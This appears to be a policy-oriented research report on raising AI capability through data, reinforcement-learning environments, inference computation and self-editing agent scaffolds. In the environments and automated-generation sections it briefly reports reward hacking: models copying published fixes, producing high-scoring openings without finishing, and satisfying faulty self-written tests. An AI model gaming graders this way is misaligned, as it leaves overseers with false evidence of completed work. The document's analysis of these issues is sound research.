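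Distillation trains a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger or more specialised model (the teacher). The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from its full set of probabilities for the next token. The probabilities carry more information. For example, if the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6% as the capital of Australia, the student learns which mistake is plausible as well as which answer is right. DistilBERT used distillation to produce a smaller model, while Reflection used it to combine several specialised teachers, including one for safety, in a single model. Reflection's method is on-policy, meaning that the student writes the answers and the teachers supply the probabilities, so the student gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

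### Repeating a filtered set

Strict filtering leaves large training runs short of text, as Patel and Han pointed out. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token web sample, the strictest keeping 2.1% of it. They trained models of many sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version, passing over the text repeatedly. Most of the filtered versions produced better results than the full sample for the smallest models. Models with at least 330 million weights eventually did best when trained on the full sample. The larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled at random.

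Filtering is still useful today. Mohri and colleagues project that, for a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text from a standard filter at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite. But filters should loosen as compute grows. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best share of a web collection to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³.

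How many times a developer can usefully repeat good text is less settled. A common rule of thumb is that returns diminish after about four passes. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that repeating a strictly filtered German collection well beyond that still gave better results than training on fresh random text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) concludes that larger models should make fewer passes over a fixed collection. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that models gain more from repeated text when trained with smaller batches, which use fewer tokens for each weight update.

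Rewriting existing text is another way to deal with a shortage of training data. DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. The models scored 46.2% when trained on fresh web text, 45.5% when trained on half as much text seen twice, and 50.4% when trained on a mix of web text and DatologyAI's rewritten data. However, the rewriting model had learned from far more than 20 billion tokens, so it may have added knowledge that wasn't in the original text.

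### Training on model output

Models tend to under-produce whatever is rare in their training data. If a proof technique appears in 1% of documents and each model uses it half as often as it appears in its training data, it appears in 0.5% of the first model's output and 0.25% of the output of a second model trained only on the first's. Researchers call the resulting loss of diversity model collapse. Kang and colleagues found no sign of it with rewritten web text, but saw the predicted pattern when they mixed in synthetic textbooks. They tested only one round of training on synthetic data, so their results can't rule out a slow loss over many generations of models.

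Developers can slow the loss by starting from human documents and keeping real text in the mixture. They can also vary the formats and the generating models, as Reflection did. A model trained only on the original collection can still write useful additions to it. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), such a model wrote new documents related to existing ones. A 3-billion-weight network trained with them performed about as well as a 6-billion-weight network trained without them, though each did better on some benchmarks. If a restriction also capped network size, synthetic data could make up for some of the lost capability.

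Errors are harder to deal with than lost diversity, especially on difficult problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 200 correct solutions and 40 accepted errors, so 17% of the kept data is wrong. If the model is right 1% of the time, the same number of attempts produces 10 correct solutions and about 50 accepted errors, so 83% of the kept data is wrong. A checker that works well for routine problems can therefore fail on problems the model rarely solves, where new data would be most valuable.

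### Data aimed at benchmarks

Like targeted data, ordinary quality filters may carry a risk of improving test scores more than performance on real work. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, training on text that a quality classifier rated highly did not speed up learning on lower-rated text.

One remedy is to judge data by tests it wasn't chosen for. Reflection and Kang and colleagues both used loss on varied held-out text, which is harder to improve by accident than a familiar multiple-choice benchmark. The other remedy is to pay for data that covers more tasks. If training on one kind of spreadsheet task doesn't help much with another, the developer can build data for both. Progress is still possible when generalization is poor, but it is more expensive because each new skill needs its own data.

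### The human-quality ceiling

Most of these methods rely on the quality of existing human writing, expertise or software. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get this way. Filtering removes text far below the ceiling, and rewriting produces more text near it. Developers have also been paying for data closer to the ceiling. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at about $150 an hour, to build financial models as demonstrations. To get data above the ceiling, developers would have to construct better examples than any that exist.

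Davidson expects this to slow progress without stopping it, partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Experts can already mark answers to problems they can't solve themselves. An AI system could also spend a long time on one demonstration and then train its successor to reach the same standard quickly. The checker example suggests that these arguments are strong in formal mathematics, where a proof checker accepts almost no wrong answers, and in programming when the tests are thorough. They are much weaker for skills like choosing which research question to pursue, where a bad choice may not become apparent for months.

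Davidson also argues that progress could still accelerate above the ceiling, because the handicap applies equally to every step. If two successive advances would have taken 4 months and 1 month, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still faster. But this depends on the handicap staying roughly constant, and it could grow if checking gets harder as the work gets more advanced. In this example, the acceleration would end if the second advance took more than 6 times as long as it originally would have. If the original times were 4 months and 3 months, anything more than a doubling of the second would be enough.

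A second slowdown Davidson describes comes from the lack of training data about new techniques. Current models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written tutorials, discussions and programs. No such material would exist for a technique that an AI system had just invented, so its successors would understand the technique less well until someone produced some. Davidson would be surprised if the two slowdowns together more than doubled the length of a rapid, AI-driven burst of software progress.

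Davidson's test is whether progress has slowed in the many fields where data is already close to the ceiling. If it hasn't, the effect is probably small. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an outside finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That counts against a large slowdown so far, but it is only weak evidence about data in particular, since AI assistance could have hidden a growing shortage. The underlying analysis, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The continuing fall in pretraining loss that Kaplan published for Anthropic is even weaker evidence, because the ceiling matters least for predicting human text, where human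 text is exactly the right training data.

An architecture-only restriction would affect Davidson's two slowdowns differently. It would leave the ceiling on data quality unchanged, but it would ease the shortage of literature on new techniques, because AI researchers would keep working with network designs that are already well documented. It could also block one way of reducing the need for data. Davidson thinks that models might learn new jobs from far fewer examples by building up internal "thoughts" as they work, and that this would plausibly require architectural changes as large as the transformer.

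## Raising capability through reinforcement-learning environments

Reinforcement learning can take a model past the quality of human-written examples, because the model learns from its own attempts. The developer only needs a reliable way to tell which attempts worked.

### One task from start to finish

For the program that crashes when it averages an empty list, a developer copies the project's code as it stood just before someone fixed the bug, and adds an operating system and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The model gets a prompt to fix the crash. It opens the file, runs the program, reads the error message, changes a few lines and tries again, perhaps over dozens of steps. When it stops, the grader runs the project's tests. These include tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, as well as tests that already passed and should still pass, which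 catch repairs that break something else. The reward is 1 if all these tests pass and 0 otherwise.

The model attempts the same task several times, and because it picks tokens partly at random, the attempts differ. The basic rule for updating the weights afterwards, known as a policy gradient, is

θ ← θ + η Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇θ log πθ(yᵢ | x).

Here x is the task, yᵢ is the i-th attempt, and πθ(yᵢ | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ produces that attempt. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the attempt more likely, and η sets the size of the step. Aᵢ is the attempt's advantage, which is positive if the attempt did better than expected and negative if it did worse, so the update makes good attempts more likely and bad ones less likely.

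A common way to calculate the advantage is to compare the attempts with one another. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give this group-relative score as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If three of the four had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only 0.58. A rare success therefore changes the weights more than a routine one. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards, however much computation the attempts used.

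In this simple version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful repair included unnecessary steps, the update makes those steps more likely too. The updates come to favor the useful steps only over many tasks, because useful steps appear in successful attempts more often than in failed ones.

### What makes an environment useful, and what it costs

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI in 2026. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. A model asked to fix a bug might instead search the web for the published solution or copy the human fix from the project's later history. One founder said that closing such gaps takes many rounds of checking.

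Tasks also need the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. This is because the group-relative score is useful for training only when a group of attempts contains both a success and a failure. If the model succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both with probability 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. For a task with a 2% success rate, that is about 15% with eight attempts and 73% with 64. Hard tasks are therefore usable but need many attempts. A good collection also includes some tasks the model cannot yet solve, since it may be able to solve them later in training.

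Partial credit can make hard tasks more useful for training. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on long office tasks whose graders checked several conditions separately. In a trial with four attempts per task, the model fully completed 16.8% of the tasks at least once, but earned some reward on 82.7% when partial completion and basic effort also counted. Partial credit also gives the model more ways to score without finishing. Mehta and colleagues dropped an earlier scheme that rewarded the opening parts of an attempt because the model learned to produce high-scoring openings instead of completing the work.

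Variety matters because a model can otherwise learn the quirks of one grader or website. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, warns that repetitive tasks can waste attempts or encourage such shortcuts. But one of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks to draw on shared skills, so that practice on one helps with the next.

The interviewees said most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to build, though rare software tasks reach $20,000. A simple replica of a website costs around $20,000 and a good replica of a complex product like Slack about $300,000, but one replica can support hundreds of tasks. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate from Mechanize, an environment company, that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task. A broken grader can waste that compute, which would outweigh a few hundred dollars saved on building the task.

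Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, which is still small beside OpenAI's projected $19 billion of research compute for 2026. The interviewees saw quality control as the main bottleneck, ahead of finding experts. They also reported growing demand for office work such as filing expenses and updating customer records, while demand for mathematics might be shrinking. Mathematics problems are cheap to make and easy to grade, but one founder said training on them transferred less well to other skills.

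### Automated generation and self-play

AI systems can now do much of the work of building environments. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a system in which a parser, a generator and a validator agent turn a request like "generate 10 email management tasks, medium difficulty" into working environments. The system retries a faulty environment up to three times before discarding it. It produced 1,040 environments for $80 in model fees, or about 8 cents each. This shows that simple environments have become cheap, but the figure doesn't cover faithful replicas of applications like Slack, because the environments use mock versions of services such as email.

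Automation also makes it easier to control difficulty. *AutoGym* (2026) starts from a blueprint that sets features such as how many steps a task needs and how many distractions it contains, then adjusts those settings as the model improves. *Composition-RL* (2026) makes harder problems by joining existing ones whose answers can be checked. After training on pairs of problems, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4% on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. For a 30-billion-weight model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%.

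This resembles self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, learned this way without studying any human games. The rules determined exactly who had won, and its opponent always matched its strength. Language models lack both advantages in most kinds of work. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model with random weights would also almost never earn a reward, because it has so many possible outputs. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model.

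Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests treating environment generation by AI as a form of self-play, since it replaces human labour with computation. The weak point is grading, because a model that sets its own tasks can also write faulty tests, which its successor would learn to satisfy.

Better models could build better environments, which would train better models. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) accepts that this loop could accelerate progress, but expects its effect to grow gradually, because AI systems can help people make mediocre environments well before they can make good ones alone. The same essay argues that better environments drove much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements to them should mostly sustain the existing trend. If that is right, a rule that did not restrict environments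 would leave one of the trend's main causes in place.

### Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, a month after Grok 4.5. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) describes it largely as further training of Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) reports a rise from 56 to 61 on a composite of nine benchmarks, from 54% to 65.9% on the software benchmark DeepSWE, and from 15.7% to 26% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

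The release does not isolate the effect of post-training, because the base model changed too. Before fine-tuning, Grok 4.6 went through a longer "supplemental training run" than its predecessor, with model-generated reasoning data, engineering data and an improved optimizer. SpaceXAI then had Grok 4.5 regenerate the fine-tuning examples, and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from office work to computer-aided design. The account does not include separate figures for these stages or specify whether the architecture changed. It does show how much a developer can gain in a month by combining data and training work that an architecture-only restriction would permit.

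### New ability or better use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or just makes them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). If training raises the 1% to 50%, pass@1 on problems like this rises by 49 percentage points, but pass@256 rises by only about 8.

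According to Cai and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 2025. Their trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models matched or overtook them when given many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to training that commits the model to one approach on problems the base model occasionally solved with another.

Much of the gain from reinforcement learning can come from changing a small share of tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-weight base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model succeeded on 10.0% of attempts and the trained one on 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models'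 first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

The base model could evidently write most of a good solution once steered. A method that sharpened the model's preference for its own most likely answers brought no consistent gain on AIME, so the steering did more than strengthen that preference. The few borrowed tokens also nearly doubled the length of the answers, so they had a large effect on the text that followed.

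Shen and colleagues found evidence for both sides in chess, where they could check every move. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games and then on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Pass@1 therefore rose, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models.

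*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested models on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. After RL training, the models could handle more numbers than their training problems contained and build expressions with unfamiliar structures, although some structures remained difficult. This suggests that the models learned to recombine smaller skills.

Cai and colleagues' curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5. In each of three rounds, they found problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them before further reinforcement learning. The trained models could solve 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts. The teacher may have supplied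 the new methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning created them, but their source makes little practical difference to a developer who can use both techniques.

The evidence from agents is weaker than it first appears. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions in which the second search depends on what the first one finds. Given 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 out of 100 and the base model solved 77. The trained model gained five questions that the base model had failed and lost one that it had solved, which Zhai and colleagues interpret as an expansion of ability. However, on mathematics problems that the training did not cover, the trained model gained three and lost three, so changes of this size could easily be noise.

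Whether training adds a new ability or brings out an existing one depends partly on how many attempts count as a fair test. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. Nobody could have used the base model to do the task, even though the training could be described as bringing out an ability that was already there.

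If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. That limit can still change while the architecture stays fixed. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more data also improved faster during reinforcement learning.

### Ord's argument about scaling

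Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. For most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of new information, while a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for a whole attempt. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For an agent's attempt of a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less. The reward provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 5% success rate, it provides about 0.29 bits on average.

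Ord infers that reinforcement learning will produce deep skill in the tasks developers choose, but less of the broad, unplanned improvement that came with larger pretraining runs. From OpenAI's charts, Ord estimates that raising a benchmark score from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute, or 100 times more inference compute. Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because they started from a small base. A tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if the two start out equal.

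Ord acknowledges several limits to the information argument. The figures give the most a model could learn, not how much it does learn, and graders that give partial credit can provide more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others, so learning whether a repair worked helps more than learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

The argument has another gap. A fixed inefficiency multiplies the compute needed for every gain by the same factor, but doesn't make returns diminish faster. For that, the inefficiency has to grow during training, as it does when attempts get longer. Training too often on too few tasks could also slow the gains, and more environments would help with that.

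Redwood Research, writing before Ord's essay, expected each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute to bring roughly equal gains for at least another two or three orders of magnitude. Shen and colleagues observed this pattern in chess before scores approached their ceiling. The pattern is compatible with Ord's concern, because each gain requires ten times as much compute as the last and further gains soon become too expensive. But Shen and colleagues found that the best share of compute to devote to reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow predictable power laws. Developers could use such laws to plan large runs from small ones and waste less compute.

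Frontier progress has been faster since reinforcement learning became important. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This is evidence against an early stall in progress, but it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because reasoning models also use more computation at inference. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify, which would fit Ord's prediction of narrower gains.

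### Transfer between environments

Ord's prediction about breadth is easier to test directly, by training a model in one environment and measuring it in another. Mehta and colleagues trained a 122-billion-weight open model on 363 office-type tasks, none of which involved software engineering. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands, then tested its predictions in other settings. *LatentGym* (2026) used simple environments such as Hangman, training on three and testing on a fourth. *State2State* (2026) tested transfer between two text-based worlds, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld.

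| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | Office-type tasks | Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 20.5% to 26.3% |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Predicting terminal responses | Predicting responses in software, search and tool use | Up 11.5, 11.8 and 5.0 points |
| *LatentGym* | Three simple environments | A fourth | Reward up 14% on average |
| *State2State* | Human-written ScienceWorld tasks | ALFWorld | Little transfer |
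| Zhai and colleagues | Questions that need searches | Mathematics without tools | No net change |

The result from Mehta and colleagues is the most relevant to frontier agents. Their model improved on all four of the other outside benchmarks they report, though less than on unseen tasks from its own collection, where its score rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. On software repairs, it also ran formal tests in 73% of attempts, up from 38%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. The training may have carried over because checking one's work is useful in both spreadsheets and programs.

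But this was a single training run. It began with fine-tuning on 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, so some of the gain may have come from distillation. Mehta and colleagues also work for Surge AI, which sells environments.

Transfer to harder versions of familiar tasks seems more dependable. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained models on tasks that needed at most 14 tool calls and tested them on tasks that needed up to 28. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights kept improving on the longer tasks as training progressed, while one with 1.7 billion declined late in training. All three sizes also improved on new combinations of familiar environments.

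In these results, models also improve on tasks they haven't practised, which contradicts a strong version of Ord's prediction. But the gains shrink or disappear when the new task has little in common with the practised ones, which fits a weaker version. As with training data, each kind of work that differs greatly from the practised tasks therefore needs its own environments, and progress will be fastest where a program can generate tasks for a few cents and grade them reliably.

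## Raising capability through inference-time computation and agent scaffolding

A developer can make a finished model more capable without changing its weights, either by using more computation on each task or by improving the scaffold. Both methods also produce records of successful work, and training on those records moves part of the gain into the weights.

### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and search

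The simplest way to use more computation is to let the model write a longer chain of thought, so it can split a problem into steps, check results and backtrack from mistakes. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens adds 10 points, adding another 10 takes a total of 100,000 tokens.

A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

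1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.05, the chance that at least one of k = 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using a benchmark's average success rate as p can give a misleading result. If the average is 5%, the model might have a 10% chance per attempt on half the problems and no chance on the rest. Fifty attempts would then solve about 50% of the problems, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

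Repeated attempts help only if someone or something can recognize the right answer. Picking one of the 50 answers at random succeeds 5% of the time, the same as a single attempt. As with generated training data, an imperfect checker solves only part of this problem. If it accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts in this example are wrong, however many attempts the model makes.

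Without a checker, the developer can sample many answers and use the most common one. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10%, the most common answer in 100 attempts will almost always be correct. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, more attempts make the developer more likely to choose it.

A verifier that can judge unfinished work reduces the computation needed far more than one that can judge only finished work. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof about once in 1,024 attempts, which is roughly 10,000 steps of work. If a verifier can tell whether each step is right as soon as the model writes it, the model needs about two tries per step, or 20 in all. Tree search uses this idea by keeping several partial solutions and extending the ones the verifier scores highest. Few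 verifiers outside formal mathematics are nearly this reliable, so real savings are smaller.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, measured how much the benefit of repeated attempts depends on recognizing the best one. They gave three models five attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. When each model chose its own best attempt, the average score rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. When the benchmark's tests were used to choose, it rose from 67.6% to 82.0%. The models therefore captured less than a third of the available gain, and most users don't have a perfect set of tests to choose with.

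Test results also help a model produce better attempts. When the models could read the results and revise, they solved 87.1% of the tasks within five attempts, compared with 82.0% for five independent attempts. Revision without test results added only about one point on average, although it lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 73.0%.

### How much of the gain comes from inference

The gains from reinforcement learning and inference-time computation are hard to separate, because the training teaches a model to use longer reasoning well. Epoch AI's benchmark data allow a rough split by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was probably the model Anthropic trained it from. Their score gap at equal answer length is the gain from training alone, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

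| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, competition mathematics | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME, harder competition mathematics | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA. Epoch AI's researchers had attributed about half of the gain to longer reasoning. They measured the effect of training by switching off the new model's reasoning, but its answers were still about twice as long as the old model's, so some of the gain they credited to training probably came from extra inference.

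The split comes from one pair of models, from 2024 and 2025, and assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of length, which can't hold near 0% or 100%. The older model might also not have gained as much from 30 times as many tokens. The percentages are best read as the share of the improvement that users pay for again with every question. Training costs the same however many questions a model answers, whereas making 50 attempts at each question multiplies the cost of answering by 50. Heavy inference therefore makes most sense for a few valuable problems, as is often the case in research.

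### Turning search into training data

Training a model on checked solutions found through search can teach it to do in one attempt what used to take several, so computation used for search can reduce the computation needed for later answers. The improved model can then search again and find solutions it could not find before. AlphaZero improved this way by training its network to assign higher probability to the moves its search had selected, then searching with the improved network.

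Suppose a model solves a type of problem 5% of the time. With ten attempts and a perfect checker, it succeeds 40% of the time. If training closes half the gap between these two rates, the model succeeds 23% of the time in a single attempt and 92% of the time in ten. A second round of training that closes half the new gap raises the single-attempt rate to about 57%.

The search can soon save as much computation as it used. Making 50 attempts at each of 10,000 training problems takes 500,000 attempts. If the trained model can then do in one attempt what used to take 50, each later use saves 49, and about 10,200 uses save as many attempts as the search took, not counting the computation used for training.

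Reinforcement learning is a continuous version of the same loop, with groups of attempts as the search and the grader as the checker, so the model still learns nothing from problems it never solves and still picks up the checker's mistakes. The 4 to 9 points that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained at equal length came from changes to its weights, so users no longer had to pay for extra tokens to get them. Under an architecture-only restriction, a developer could keep running this loop indefinitely, spending heavily on computing to produce new weights for the same approved network.

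### What a scaffold contributes

A scaffold's prompts, tools, memory and control logic determine what the model sees and what it can do. Suppose an agent is fixing a crash in a program that averages a list. The prompt might include an instruction to reproduce the crash first. The tools let the agent edit files and run commands, the memory holds notes on what it has tried, and the control logic stops it after 50 commands. According to Ren and colleagues, changes to these parts are usually quicker to make and easier to reverse than changes to the weights.

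The choice of scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. In leaderboard results collected by Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) in *Meta-Harness*, Claude Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench 2, an earlier version of the same set of tasks, ranged from 58.0% to 81.8% depending on the scaffold. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the top score from its published code, but the next best, 76.4%, was 18 points above the lowest.

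### One cycle of automated improvement

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) had models improve their own scaffolds while the weights stayed fixed. Each model began with a short prompt and basic tools for handling files and running commands.

The cycle starts with the agent attempting a set of practice tasks while the system records everything the agent does. The system then clusters the failures by what the grader rejected, what the agent was doing wrong and how that behaviour contributed to the failure. Two attempts that both ran out of time can therefore land in different clusters. For example, one agent may have kept repeating a broken command while the other never stopped exploring, and these problems need different fixes.

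Next, the same model reads a summary of the main clusters and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. MiniMax M2.5 often finished without creating the file a task required. One of its edits added an instruction for the agent to create a rough version of the required output as early as possible and improve it afterwards. Another added an instruction, triggered after 50 tool messages, for the agent to stop repeating itself and pick the smallest remaining step.

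The system tests each edited scaffold on the practice tasks and on a second set whose records the model never sees. It keeps an edit only if neither score falls and at least one rises, then merges the accepted edits and repeats the process. On a task to count the tokens in a dataset, the agent with the original scaffold explored at length and produced no answer file. With the edited scaffold, it found the right part of the dataset, computed the count, wrote it to a file and read the file back to check it.

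Scores rose in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. MiniMax M2.5 went from 42.2% to 53.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, which tests work across several applications, but only from 52.0% to 55.5% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. However, the second set of tasks is also used to select which edits to keep, so it isn't an independent test. If chance is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, a useless edit passes on both sets about a quarter of the time, which can inflate the reported gains.

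### HarnessX and the gains of weaker models

*HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, covers more benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 edited scaffolds for three other models over up to 15 rounds. Scores improved in 14 of 15 configurations, by an average of 14.5 points and a maximum of 44.0.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 83.6 → 94.8 | 76.9 → 97.8 | 53.0 → 97.0 |
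| WebShop (online shopping) | 60.0 → 76.0 | 55.0 → 73.0 | 36.0 → 49.0 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 73.8 → 83.5 | 73.8 → 73.8 | 20.3 → 37.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 76.4 → 87.3 | 45.5 → 63.6 | 23.6 → 41.8 |
| τ³-Bench (customer service) | 89.6 → 95.0 | 76.2 → 90.7 | 93.5 → 94.6 |

The Darwin Agent Team concludes that weaker models gain more, presumably because a scaffold can correct mistakes that stronger models already avoid. The results on ALFWorld and GAIA fit this well. On WebShop, however, the small Qwen model started lowest and gained least. On τ³-Bench, the same Qwen model started near the ceiling and had little room to improve.

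These are the best scores from any round, on the same tasks that guided the edits, with two attempts allowed per task. GPT-5.4 peaked at 63.6% on SWE-bench Verified in round 3 but fell to 50.9% by round 5 because later edits broke things earlier ones had fixed. With a single scaffold, its GAIA score ended at 49.5%, well below where it started. Keeping several scaffolds and sending each task to the one with the best record on similar tasks raised the final score to 87.4%. But that record came from the same tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the routing would work on new ones.

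### Systems that edit themselves

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. The system picks a coding agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies its own failures, chooses a feature to add and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because later versions can build on a change that at first lowered the score. The best agent's ancestry included two such drops in score.

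After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the system's score on part of SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without the archive, or with an editor that never changed, did worse. One feature the system discovered was making several attempts and having a model choose the best, so some of the improvement came from using more computation per task.

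In Meta-Harness, a coding agent, Claude Code, rewrites the scaffold for another model and can read the code, scores and full logs of every earlier candidate. In a text-classification experiment, the median scaffold it proposed scored 50.0% when it had access to all three, 34.6% with only code and scores, and 34.9% with written summaries in place of the logs. Finding out why an agent failed apparently depends on details that summaries leave out.

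*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by combining the agent that does the tasks and the agent that edits it into one program, so the procedure for generating improvements can also change. If a second editor were added to improve the first, that second editor would itself stay fixed.

This matters for runaway progress only if better agents are also better at editing agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that they are, since editing an agent is a coding task. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI (2026) tested this directly in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They had the company's research agent rewrite a simpler version of itself for eight days. The system kept 7 of 99 proposed rewrites, and the score on a mix of AI research tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.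 Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites.

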